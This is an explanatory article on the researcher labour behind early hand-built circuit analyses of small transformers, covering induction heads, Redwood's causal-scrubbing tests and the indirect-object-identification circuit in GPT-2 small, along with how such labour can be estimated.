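# How much researcher time the first hand-built circuit analyses of small transformers took

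## What a circuit analysis involves and how its labour can be counted

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of machine-learning research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. In circuit analysis, one of its main methods, researchers pick one narrow thing a model can do, find the few internal parts most responsible for it, and describe what each part contributes. Between 2021 and 2023, several small groups did this by hand for language models, on tasks such as choosing the right name to end a sentence or completing a range of years. They described their findings in detail but hardly documented how long the work took. That time is important for judging whether people could examine a large model in the same way.

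### The parts of a transformer

Transformers are the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer language model takes in a text and produces a score for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that encodes the token and its position in the text. These vectors, one for each position, make up the residual stream. Every later component takes its input from the residual stream and adds its output back to it, so the stream is always the sum of the original vectors and everything the components have added so far.

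Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers do the adding. An attention head moves information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. Some of its learned numbers determine which positions it draws on, or "attends to", and others determine what it copies from them. An MLP layer transforms the information held at one position without moving it. Each layer of the model contains a set of attention heads followed by one MLP layer. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and several of the early analyses used, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLP layers. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, the raw scores for each possible next token, and computes probabilities from them.

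Because all components add to the same stream, a head in layer 2 can directly affect a head in layer 9. The number of possible connections therefore grows much faster than the number of parts, and a person looking for a circuit has to discard nearly all of them. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) counted about 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small, a tiny model by present standards.

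### Circuits and the experiments that isolate them

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small correctly predicts "Mary" as the next word in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Much of the vocabulary used in later analyses comes from this paper.

The researchers measured how well the model does the task by the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for a wrong one, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 such sentences, the average was 3.56. The ratio of two probabilities is the exponential of the difference in their logits, so a difference of this size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) explains in its review of the methods that a component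 that raises the scores of both names equally leaves the logit difference unchanged, so the researcher does not mistake it for one that distinguishes Mary from John.

A circuit is a subgraph of the model's components that accounts for most of one behaviour on a chosen set of prompts. Researchers in this line of work claimed to have found only what a given head does on sentences of one pattern, not everything it does.

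To find out whether a component belongs to the circuit, researchers ablate it, which means removing its contribution, and measure the change in the logit difference. The crudest method is to set the component's output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the usual average output as a baseline. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, so they substituted the component's average output over sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". These sentences have the same grammar as the originals but no repeated name. However, an averaged output may be one that the model never produces in normal use, just as the average of points on a circle lies at the centre, where there are no points. A third method is to substitute the component's output on another single prompt.

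Activation patching makes systematic use of that third option. It takes three runs of the model:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and store every component's output.
2. Run it on an altered sentence that lacks the clue, and store those outputs too.
3. Run the original sentence again, but overwrite one component's output with its stored output from the altered sentence.

If the logit difference drops in the third run, the component was carrying something the task needs. Researchers also patch in the opposite direction, putting an original output into the altered run to see whether that alone restores the behaviour. Wang and colleagues introduced a narrower version, path patching, for their study. A head may influence the answer directly or through other heads, and path patching replaces only what one component passes directly to another, so researchers can tell which components affect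 which.

Researchers usually test a candidate circuit for faithfulness, meaning how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour on the task. Wang and colleagues ablated everything outside their circuit and compared the average logit difference with the full model's 3.56. The gap was 0.46, or 13%, so by this measure the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance. They added two further criteria. Completeness requires the circuit and the full model to still behave alike when the same parts are removed from both, and minimality requires that every part of the circuit be needed. Completeness is hard to check because their circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets that one could remove, and the researchers could only sample them.

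A high faithfulness score is weaker evidence than it looks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers, cites work showing that the score depends on how the experimenter carries out the ablation, and that a circuit can match the model well on average but badly on individual prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues found another source of inflation. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of each selected component during the test, including those the search did not select. Keeping only the selected connections lowered the measured accuracy of their circuits by up to 85 percentage points.

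Causal scrubbing is a stricter test, published in 2022 by researchers at Redwood Research, the AI safety laboratory where most of Wang's group worked. It replaces activations throughout the model with activations from other prompts that the proposed explanation treats as equivalent. A large drop in performance shows that the explanation is wrong or incomplete, but passing the test does not confirm it, because a different explanation might also pass. Alexandre Variengien, who co-wrote the name study, later applied causal scrubbing to its circuit. In one version of the test, the model kept an average of 22% of its logit difference, with a very wide spread. Variengien was unsure how to interpret the number and still thought the circuit was one of the best small descriptions available.

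Whether a circuit that scores 87% on one test and 22% on another is finished depends on which test the researchers accept, so the hours they report or imply cover only the work done before they chose to stop. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this when they list checks on two types of head that they "omitted due to time constraints".

### The manual workflow

Conmy and colleagues compared several of the hand-built analyses and found that the researchers had followed roughly the same procedure. Arthur Conmy also co-wrote the name study, so the description is partly first-hand.

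The work starts with a behaviour that the model shows reliably. The researchers write a set of prompts that bring it out, usually from templates, and choose a metric such as the logit difference. They also need altered prompts for patching, which take some thought to design. Wang and colleagues could not average over their ordinary sentences, because every sentence repeats a name and the average would have preserved that information.

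The researchers next choose the units of the graph, which can be whole attention heads and MLP layers, single neurons, or heads split by the position in the text at which they act. Finer units give a more exact account but many more things to test. Wang and colleagues concentrated on attention heads and left the MLP layers largely unexamined, which narrowed the search considerably.

The researchers then patch repeatedly, usually working backwards from the output. They find the components that affect the logits directly, then the components that feed those, and so on towards the input, dropping any that make no difference. The remaining components form the circuit. Conmy and colleagues describe this step as time-consuming and automated it with an algorithm called ACDC.

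Once researchers have a list of surviving heads, they still have to work out what each one does. They look at which words a head attends to, guess at its function, and design an experiment that could prove the guess wrong. Sharkey and colleagues call this stage "less formulaic" than the earlier ones, since it depends on intuition and on experiments designed for each component. They also note that papers rarely show the repeated guessing and testing, and usually present only the final description. This is a serious gap for anyone trying to reconstruct the labour, because the discarded guesses took time but can't be counted from the papers.

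Accounts differ on how much of the workflow repeats. *MechRL* (2026), a paper on training software agents to do the search, says researchers choose the behaviour and units once for each behaviour, and only the pruning is long and iterative. Conmy and colleagues describe people going back through all the steps with slightly different prompts or units until the explanation satisfies them. The second description is more credible for work by hand because it comes from someone who had just done it. It also implies that researchers spend time designing prompts repeatedly. Nobody has published a breakdown of hours by step, so it is unclear whether patching or interpretation took longer in the original studies.

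### Counting the labour

The labour in an analysis is the sum, over everyone who worked on it, of the months each person worked multiplied by the fraction of full time that person gave to it:

L = m₁f₁ + m₂f₂ + … + mₙfₙ

where mᵢ is the number of months for person i and fᵢ the fraction. The unit is the person-month, one person working full time for one month, or 160 hours at four weeks of 40 hours.

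Elapsed time, by contrast, is the calendar time from the start of a project to its publication, however many people worked on it. Suppose a paper has four authors and appears five months after the first experiment. If all four worked on it full time, it took 20 person-months, or 3,200 hours. If one worked full time and the other three gave it a tenth of their time, it took 6.5 person-months, or 1,040 hours. The title page and dates would be the same in both cases, but the first took about three times as much labour.

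Multiplying the number of authors by the elapsed months gives an upper limit on labour only if nobody else did any of the work, and acknowledgements suggest that other people often did. Conmy and colleagues thank Haoxing Du for work on an early tool and Oliver Hayman for an earlier prototype, and neither is an author of the paper. In *Automatic patching for discovering circuits*, an early post about the project, Conmy describes building the prototype with Du on Redwood's in-house software, which was not yet public. Writing that software also took time, and part of that time should be counted towards every analysis that used it. Practitioners still have to join up several incompatible codebases and write connecting code for each combination of methods, according to *CircuitKIT* (2026), which introduces a software package meant to help with the problem.

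Supervision is just as hard to see, because an author list does not show whether a senior researcher ran experiments every day or came to a weekly meeting. Some guidance also comes from people who are not listed. For example, Conmy says that conversations with three colleagues outside the 2023 paper's author list shaped the algorithm.

Abandoned tasks are probably the largest omission, and the hardest to estimate. Researchers chose behaviours that looked easy to define and study. Sharkey and colleagues warn that this gives a misleading impression of how hard the method would be on an arbitrary task, and mention that attempts on less convenient ones have gone worse. When a group tries three behaviours and publishes only the one that yields a clean circuit, the paper accounts for the time spent on one attempt. The time per published circuit is therefore lower than the time needed to find a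 circuit for a chosen behaviour, which is the relevant figure for planning.

Writing and peer review, by contrast, inflate the count, since a manuscript can sit with reviewers for months while its authors work on something else. Wang and colleagues posted their paper in November 2022 and the conference version followed in 2023, so counting to the later date adds months of elapsed time but little work. Where a preprint exists, its date is the better end date.

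A first analysis also takes more researcher time than a repeat. Someone repeating a study already has its prompts, its metric and usually its code, and knows that a circuit exists and roughly what kinds of head it contains. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC largely on behaviours that people had already explained. The time that software or a newcomer needs to recover a known circuit therefore does not measure how much time the discoverers spent.

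Figures for effort therefore fall into three grades. A figure is *stated* when the researchers who did the work report it themselves. It is *bounded* when known dates or the fixed length of a research programme limit it. For example, someone who did a project during a one-month programme spent at most one person-month on it, unless they also worked on it before or after. A figure is *estimated* when it rests on assumptions about who worked how much, as in the invented case above, and it is only as reliable as those assumptions. Stated figures are the only ones based on direct knowledge, but they can still mislead if the researcher misremembers or leaves out the supervisor's time.

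Few papers state how much researcher time the analyses took. Conmy and colleagues attribute the early circuits to "considerable effort and intuition". Sharkey and colleagues write of "considerable manual researcher effort". Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), who built an AI system to take over the interpretation stage, write in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* that earlier analyses "typically required substantial time" and more than one researcher. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes manual circuit finding as "labor-intensive". None of these descriptions includes a number, even though three of the four appear in arguments for automation, where the time saved would be the obvious figure to give. Papers report machine time more carefully. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that extracting 75 circuits with ACDC took about 736 hours of GPU time, a little under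 ten hours per circuit.

When a study doesn't report how long the work took, secondary accounts tend to say "months". That may well be right for some of the studies, but Conmy and colleagues, whose paper is a common starting point for such accounts, describe the effort without any unit of time. A duration counts as stated only if it can be traced to someone who did the work. Even then it can be ambiguous, because "it took us months" may mean calendar months for a group of five or full-time months for one person.

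## Induction heads in small attention-only models

The earliest of these analyses dates from 2021. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained tiny transformers with attention heads but no MLP layers, and worked out from the learned weights how such a model repeats a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. They called the component responsible an induction head. Their account of who did the work is more detailed than most. However, the same people were also building a general theory of attention heads, and it is hard to separate their work on the circuit from their work on the theory.

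### How an induction head works

Take the text "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", which should continue with "ley". "Dursley" is a rare word, so a tokenizer typically splits it into " D", "urs" and "ley". The statistics of English are little help in guessing what follows "urs", but the text already contains an example. A two-layer model can use it as follows:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the position just before it, and adds information about that earlier token to the residual stream. The position of the first "ley" now carries a mark for "urs".
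2. At the end of the text the current token is the second "urs". The induction head, in the second layer, compares it with the marks at all earlier positions. The mark at the first "ley" matches, so the head attends there.
3. The induction head copies the token at that position and raises the logit of "ley".

For any tokens A and B, if B followed A earlier in the text, an induction head makes B more likely when A appears again. If the current token has no earlier match, the head attends to the first token and adds almost nothing to the output.

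A standard transformer needs two layers for this. How much a head attends to an earlier position depends only on the vectors at that position and the current one. The vector for "ley" contains nothing about the token before it until a head in an earlier layer has put the information there.

### Reading the mechanism from the weights

The analysis by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treats the two functions of an attention head separately, with a query-key part for where it attends and an output-value part for what it copies. Leaving aside normalisation, the two parts are:

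score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ

output(i) = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ

Here xᵢ is the residual-stream vector at the current position and xⱼ is the vector at an earlier one. W_QK and W_OV are matrices of learned weights. The softmax function converts the scores into attention shares Aᵢⱼ, which are positive and add up to one. The query is the current position's contribution to the score, the key is the earlier position's contribution, and the value is the information that the head copies.

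In the Dursley example, the previous-token head has added P e(urs) to the position of the first "ley", where e(urs) is the vector for "urs" and P is the previous-token head's own output-value matrix. The score between the final "urs" and the first "ley" therefore includes the term

e(urs)ᵀ W_QK P e(urs)

For induction to work, this term must be large when the tokens on the two sides are the same and small when they differ. The induction head's output-value matrix must also turn the vector for "ley" into a higher logit for "ley". Both are properties of the weights, so a researcher can check them without running the model on any text.

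Elhage and colleagues started with simpler models. In a one-layer model, each head adjusts the probability of the next token based on the current token and one earlier token. The head calculates where to attend separately from what to copy, which explains some odd errors. If a head makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely, it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

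With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the full output-value table for one head has about 2.5 billion entries. That is too many to read, so the researchers summarised the table by its eigenvalues, which measure how far a matrix stretches the directions it does not turn. Positive eigenvalues mean, roughly, that groups of tokens raise their own scores, as copying requires. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying heads. The researchers conceded that this was not proof, since a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the scores of some tokens it is supposed to copy.

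The researchers then measured how strongly each second-layer head in a two-layer model draws on each first-layer head. Most pairs hardly interacted, but one first-layer head, which attended mainly to the previous token, supplied the keys for several second-layer heads. These second-layer heads were the induction heads, and all had strongly positive eigenvalues for both matching and copying. The researchers also tested the model on a random sequence of tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of English is useless, and the induction heads still attended to the right positions.

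However, one of the central diagrams was wrong because a bug in the group's own library for fast matrix arithmetic made the program calculate something other than the intended measure. The corrected diagram shows more interaction between heads. Two of the induction heads also use the output of a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens, so the simple two-head explanation was incomplete even for the model in the paper.

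### From one small model to 34

In the follow-up, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues asked whether induction heads matter in larger models. They studied in-context learning, a model's use of earlier text to predict later text, and measured it by how much lower the model's loss (prediction error) is at the 500th token than at the 50th.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" examined 34 transformers, including small models of one to six layers, with and without MLP layers, and six full-scale models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads appeared abruptly early in training, and in-context learning improved in the same short period. The gain from context rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. A nat is a unit of log probability, and a gain of 0.4 nats means the model assigns about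 1.5 times as much probability to the right token.

The timing alone could be a coincidence, so the researchers also changed the architecture to let a head's key mix the current token with the previous one, which makes induction possible in a single layer. One-layer models then acquired the in-context learning that they otherwise lack. The researchers also removed attention heads from the small models one at a time, making more than 50,000 removals across different stages of training. In small attention-only models, nearly all the in-context learning appeared to come from the induction heads.

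They did not run these ablations on the full-scale models, where the computing cost was much higher. The smallest of those has 32 attention heads and the largest has 1,600, and each test required 10,000 examples. The evidence for large models therefore consists mostly of the timing and of individual examples, such as a head in the 13-billion-parameter model that both copies random sequences and helps to translate between English, French and German. Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence:

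| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Full-scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Olsson and colleagues looked for induction heads in 34 models by writing programs that score every head on repeated random tokens. The programs measure how much a head attends to the token that should come next and how much it raises that token's logit. A head with high scores counted as an induction head regardless of how it worked internally, so the study should not be counted as 34 circuit analyses. The group could cover so many models because testing a head's behaviour was quicker than working out its mechanism. They reported that they could not fully reverse engineer the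 more complex heads in large models.

### Who did the work, and for how long

According to the contribution statement in the 2021 paper, the framework grew out of conversations and experiments among Nelson Elhage, Catherine Olsson, Neel Nanda and Chris Olah "over the last year". That year is elapsed time, and the statement does not include how much of it each person spent on the work.

Four people working full time for 12 months would put in 48 person-months, or 7,680 hours. This is a *bounded* figure, and the true number is probably well below it. Nanda said in a 2023 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP that induction heads were discovered before Nanda joined Anthropic, and that the other three did far more of the work. If the four averaged between a quarter and a half of full time over the year, the framework took 12 to 24 person-months. This is an *estimated* figure, and the paper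 contains no evidence for those fractions over others.

The paper's title page lists 25 people, but many of them contributed by training models, running the computing cluster or commenting on drafts. Counting a year for each person, which gives 300 person-months, would therefore be a poor estimate of the researcher time spent on the circuit analysis.

The year covers much more than one circuit. Olah and Nanda analyzed the toy models, and the contribution statement says they relied heavily on earlier experiments by Elhage and Olsson. If the analysis fell within that year, the two of them spent at most 24 person-months on it (*bounded*). Nanda regards the induction results as secondary to the framework, so the circuit may account for only a small part of that time. There is no published figure for the circuit alone.

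The 2022 paper gives even less basis for estimating researcher time. Olsson did most of the work, with Olah as mentor, including "many iterations of experiments" that the group left out of the final paper. The statement describing this work gives no start date or duration. The 76 days between the 2021 and 2022 papers don't limit how long the work took, because the 2021 paper announced the follow-up as forthcoming and work on the two clearly overlapped. Because of that overlap, adding a separate year for the second paper would count some of Olsson's time twice.

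Nanda also recalled on AXRP that major bugs had invalidated results several times and forced the team to rerun experiments. In the same interview, Nanda mentioned what one might do with 1,000 hours to reverse engineer GPT-2 small, as part of an argument for automating the work. That figure is hypothetical and does not record time that anyone spent.

### A cost borne once

Much of the year went into things that other researchers could reuse. The most important was the framework, including the split between the query-key and output-value parts and a method for tracing paths between heads. The group also built software. Elhage, with help from three colleagues, wrote Garcon, a library for reading and changing the internal values of models of any size. Olah wrote PySvelte, for interactive diagrams, and Elhage and Olsson built an internal website for inspecting neurons and heads. None of the developers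 reported how long the software took to build. The 2022 study used Garcon extensively, so it relied on earlier work that its contribution statement does not measure.

Finding induction heads soon took little time. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student in Amsterdam, applied the published criterion to the publicly available models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo and found likely induction heads in both. Nanda later made a heat map of induction heads in 40 open-source models and described it as a side project. The Bau Lab, a university research group, has a teaching page with a ready-made notebook that displays them in a toy model. Researchers who later found induction heads inside larger circuits could recognise them instead of having to work out what they did.

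The time spent developing the theory should be divided among all the analyses that use it. If the framework took T person-months and n analyses rely on it, each one's share is T/n. With the upper limit of 48 person-months and an illustrative ten analyses, each share would be 4.8 person-months. Attributing all of the time to induction heads would greatly overstate how long the first circuit took, while leaving it out would understate the time needed for later ones.

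Each new researcher still has to learn the theory, though. Nanda found that newcomers spent more effort on three mathematical topics in the 2021 paper than on everything else in it, and considers those topics inessential. The theory also doesn't explain much about MLP layers, which hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters and on which Elhage and colleagues had made little progress. Even induction can work differently in other models. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a second mechanism in GPT-2, in which the earlier head finds previous copies of the current token and passes on their positions, and the induction head then attends one position later. A researcher who assumed the original mechanism would have to notice the difference and redo that part of the analysis.

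### What a stricter test added

By early 2022, the explanation of induction heads in small models seemed complete, since it accounted for the weights, the attention patterns and the behaviour on random tokens. Redwood Research then tested how much of the heads' effect the explanation could reproduce.

In a comment published with the 2022 paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood described an encouraging early check that replaced the heads' real attention with idealised versions. Making the previous-token head attend only to the previous token preserved 99% of its contribution. Making the induction head attend only to exact matches, or to the first token if there was no match, preserved about 65%. Allowing it to match two tokens in a row added another 10 percentage points.

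Redwood's researchers went further in *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*. They tested explanations with the method from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, which replaces whatever an explanation treats as irrelevant with material from other text. Their model had two layers of eight attention heads each, and two of the second-layer heads did induction. On selected tokens after which induction tends to be useful, the model's loss was 0.160. It rose to 0.213 when the researchers gave the two induction heads unrelated text. They scored each explanation by how much of that 0.053 gap it closed.

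The simple explanation makes three claims about an induction head. Its queries depend only on the current token, its keys only on the previous-token head, and its values only on the token at the position it attends to. The researchers tested the claims separately and then together, and revised the explanation five times:

| Version of the explanation | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
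| Simple explanation | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Queries and keys also use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves four first-layer heads exactly as they are | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Treats three of those heads as attending only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Adds exceptions for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

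The simple explanation recovered only 35% of the effect because errors in its three claims compound, even though none of the claims was badly wrong. In every row, the combined figure is close to the product of the other three (0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 ≈ 0.36), so an explanation with several parts needs each part to be very accurate.

The weakest claim concerned the queries. An induction head in this model uses more than the current token to find a real match in the earlier text. On AXRP, Nanda gave the example of a headline that begins "Red cat found in" and appears again just before the article. Because "in" is so common, a second "Red cat found in" is much stronger evidence of repetition than a second "in" alone. The corrected diagram in the 2021 paper also showed induction heads using several recent tokens.

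The researchers did not prefer the version that scored 91%, which reached that score partly by leaving four heads untouched and so claimed very little about what those heads do. The next version was more specific but scored lower. To regain three points, the researchers had to examine individual cases where the previous-token head behaves unusually, such as after an apostrophe or the word "a", and they described even this list as incomplete. They did their most detailed work for the last few points, but it taught them the least about induction in general.

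Calling the 2021 analysis wrong would be too harsh, because Redwood tested a different model and the simple mechanism is clearly part of what its induction heads do. Some researchers on the 2022 paper guessed the 35% result roughly right before they saw it, so they already knew that the simple explanation left a lot out. Nanda considered the basic circuit real and important, but called the claim that these small models combine heads only through the keys "probably just wrong".

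The total researcher time for this circuit depends on which of at least two stopping points is used. Anthropic's group stopped when the weights and attention patterns fitted the explanation, while Redwood's researchers continued through five more versions. There is no figure, bound or estimate for the time Redwood's work took. Their post leaves out most of the exploratory work behind each revision and gives no start date or account of who did what. Research on the circuit continued until at least 2024, when *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?* by Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues examined how it forms during training.

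## Indirect-object identification in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, an existing language model trained on ordinary text, whereas Anthropic's researchers analysed small models that they had trained for the purpose. The task, which Wang and colleagues called indirect-object identification, is to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mary, who receives the drink, is the indirect object, and John is the subject. They chose this task partly because they expected it to be easy to interpret. Even so, their circuit has 26 attention heads, and they believed their study was the largest attempt so far to explain a natural behaviour of a language model from start to finish.

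Across 100,000 test sentences, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Its average probability for the right name was only 49%, with the rest spread over all other words. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses the task, puts the model's accuracy at about 80%. The circuit explains why the model scores one name above the other, but not why it predicts a name at all.

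### How the circuit chooses a name

A simple rule is enough for these sentences: find all the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. According to Wang and colleagues, the circuit implements the rule in three stages:

1. *Find the repeated name.* At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John" and record where it was. Induction heads do the same job by a different route. Previous-token heads have already marked "went" as the word that follows "John", so the induction heads at the second "John" attend to "went".
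2. *Suppress it.* At the final word, "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) attend to the second "John" and bring the record of the repetition forward. They add it to the queries of the next group of heads, which makes those heads attend less to "John".
3. *Copy the other name.* Name-mover heads, also acting at "to", attend to the names in the sentence. With "John" suppressed they attend mostly to "Mary", and they raise the logit of whatever name they attend to.

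In the models that Anthropic studied, an induction head would raise the logit of "went", but in this circuit later heads use its output to detect that "John" has occurred before and to locate that earlier occurrence. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the induction heads produce this position information.

Two more classes of attention heads complete the circuit. Negative name movers attend to names as the name movers do, but they lower the logit of the name they attend to, which works against the right answer. The researchers guessed that this keeps the model from being too confident when it is wrong. Backup name movers contribute little in normal use but take over the copying when someone removes the regular name movers.

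The labels in the table give the layer and then the head, counting both from zero, so 9.6 is the seventh head in the tenth layer.

| Class | Number | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 3 | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 |
| Previous-token | 2 | 2.2, 4.11 |
| Induction | 4 | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 |
| S-inhibition | 4 | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| Name mover | 3 | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 |
| Negative name mover | 2 | 10.7, 11.10 |
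| Backup name mover | 8 | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 |

These add up to 26. However, Wang and colleagues gave the total as 28 in their abstracts for ICLR 2023, a machine-learning conference, and for a workshop at NeurIPS 2022. The larger number almost certainly comes from an earlier draft. The preprint lists exactly 26 heads, and Variengien recommends it over the conference paper as the up-to-date version. Both conference abstracts also say the task "requires logical reasoning", a phrase missing from the preprint's abstract. It is unclear which two heads the researchers dropped. They changed their ablation method during the project, which could well have altered the list, but that is a guess.

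The preprint also describes the circuit as 1.1% of the model, counting each head separately at every position in the sentence. But the circuit's 26 heads are 18% of the model's 144.

### What the S-inhibition heads pass on

The S-inhibition heads could be steering the name movers' attention away from the word "John", or away from the position where "John" first occurred. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues altered the sentences so that one or both kinds of information were wrong or missing. Swapping the first two names ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to") keeps the repeated name but changes where it first occurs. Replacing both names with random ones keeps the positions but makes the identity of the name useless. Making Mary the giver in the original sentence changes both the repeated name and the position where it first occurs.

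The researchers stored the S-inhibition heads' outputs on each kind of altered sentence, patched them into the original, and measured the logit difference. The results roughly fit a sum:

logit difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t

Here p is 1 if the position information is correct and −1 if it is reversed, and t is 1, 0 or −1 if the information about the name itself is correct, missing or reversed. The average error was 7% of the normal logit difference. When both were reversed, the measured logit difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model preferred "John" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

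Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name. The position seems to be relative, counted as a number of words back, because adding text before the sentence changed almost nothing. The researchers considered their evidence for this thin.

"Interpretability in the Wild" also traced the position information to its source. Reversing this information in the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as reversing it in the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the name while keeping its position had less than 8% of the effect.

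### Finding the heads with path patching

The researchers worked backwards from the output. At each stage they used path patching to learn which earlier heads directly affected the heads they had just found. To test whether head 8.6 directly affects the name movers' queries, for example, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on an altered one with three unrelated names, and store every head's output from both.
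2. Run the original again with every head fixed at its stored original output, except 8.6, which gets its output from the altered sentence. Recompute the MLP layers as usual, and record the queries that the name movers would form.
3. Run the original once more, overwriting only the name movers' queries with the recorded ones. Let the rest of the model respond normally, and measure the logit difference.

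If it falls, head 8.6 was sending the name movers information they used. The researchers averaged the result over more than 200 pairs of sentences and repeated the test for each head. A "direct" path may still pass through MLP layers, so the method can find a connection between two heads without showing what happens to the information between them.

The researchers describe eight searches of this kind in tracing the circuit. Two were for heads that affect the logits directly, one for heads that affect the name movers' queries, three for heads that affect the S-inhibition heads' queries, keys and values, and two for heads that affect the induction heads' keys and queries. Two of the eight found nothing significant. A program can run each search unattended, and Conmy later helped write algorithms that rediscovered results first found by hand. But in 2022 a person had to read each result and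 choose the next target. For example, the researchers chose not to search for heads that affect the name movers' keys, because "Mary" comes too early in the sentence for its position to contain much about the task.

Each class of head then needed its own experiments. The name movers gave an average of 59% of their attention to the right name. To check that they copy names in general, the researchers took the residual stream at each name's position, applied a head's output-value matrix to it, and converted the result to logits. The original name was among the top five words more than 95% of the time, versus less than 20% for an average head. The same test with the sign reversed gave 98% for the negative name movers.

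The researchers tested the duplicate-token and induction heads on repeated sequences of random words, as Olsson and colleagues had done for induction. Head 0.10 failed this test for duplicate-token heads, so the researchers checked it on ordinary web text and found that it does attend to earlier occurrences of the current word when that word is a name. Heads 5.8 and 5.9 attend to the right word for induction, but only weakly or along with several others. The researchers labelled all three heads "fuzzy" and kept them in the circuit. Cases like these are slow to resolve because no standard test covers them.

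### Completeness and minimality

To judge whether a circuit was good enough, Wang and colleagues ablated every component outside it and compared the resulting average logit difference with the full model's. The faithfulness gap, which is the absolute difference between these two averages, was 0.46 for this circuit.

A small gap can hide a large omission. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, either of which can do the task alone. A researcher who finds only one will measure perfect faithfulness. The omission shows up only when the researcher removes the known circuit from the model and the model still does the task. The completeness criterion generalises this check. For every set of heads K inside the circuit,

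|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

should be small, where C∖K is the circuit without K and M∖K is the full model without K.

The researchers sampled these sets in three ways. Random sets gave small differences, and so did removing whole classes, such as all the name movers. The third method searched for sets that gave large differences. A program started with nothing removed, drew ten random heads from the circuit, removed the one that most increased the difference, and repeated the process. It found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference. (The circuit's faithfulness score is also 87%, by coincidence.) The circuit therefore behaves almost nothing like the model when some combinations of heads are removed. These combinations mix several classes, and one consists of two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. The researchers could not interpret them and left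 them for later work.

Minimality is the opposite check, for heads that should not be in the circuit. For each head v, there must be some set K of other heads such that, with K already gone, removing v makes a real difference:

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

The set K is necessary because the circuit is redundant, and a backup head looks useless until the researcher removes the heads it stands in for. Every head in the circuit passed, with an effect of at least 1% of the full model's logit difference. That threshold is low, and several backup heads barely met it. Removing head 9.0, for example, changed the value only from 0.45 to 0.41.

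Because the formula takes an absolute value, a head can also pass when removing it improves the circuit. With the other two name movers already gone, removing the third, 9.6, raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, which counts as evidence that 9.6 belongs in the circuit. The figures are also inconsistent. The minimality results start from 2.62 for the intact circuit, while a gap of 0.46 from the model's 3.56 implies 3.10 (or 4.02, if the circuit outperforms the model). The figures may simply come from different runs, but the discrepancy means the scores are less precise than their two decimal places suggest.

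For comparison, the researchers tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, half as many as the full circuit. It contained the name movers, S-inhibition heads and previous-token heads, plus two induction heads and two duplicate-token heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, but it did worse on completeness. Even tests with random sets and whole classes of heads showed large differences, though both circuits failed about equally under the deliberate search for bad cases.

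If the researchers had aimed only for faithfulness, they could have saved work by stopping at 13 heads, which scored better. They added the other 13, including all the backup and negative name movers, to satisfy a stricter standard, which they still did not fully meet.

### What made the work slow

At first, the researchers mistakenly used averages over the task's own sentences for their ablations. A duplicate-token head's average output still showed that a name occurred twice, though not which one. Later heads could use that information, so ablating the duplicate-token and induction heads seemed to have little effect, even though both classes turned out to be central to the circuit.

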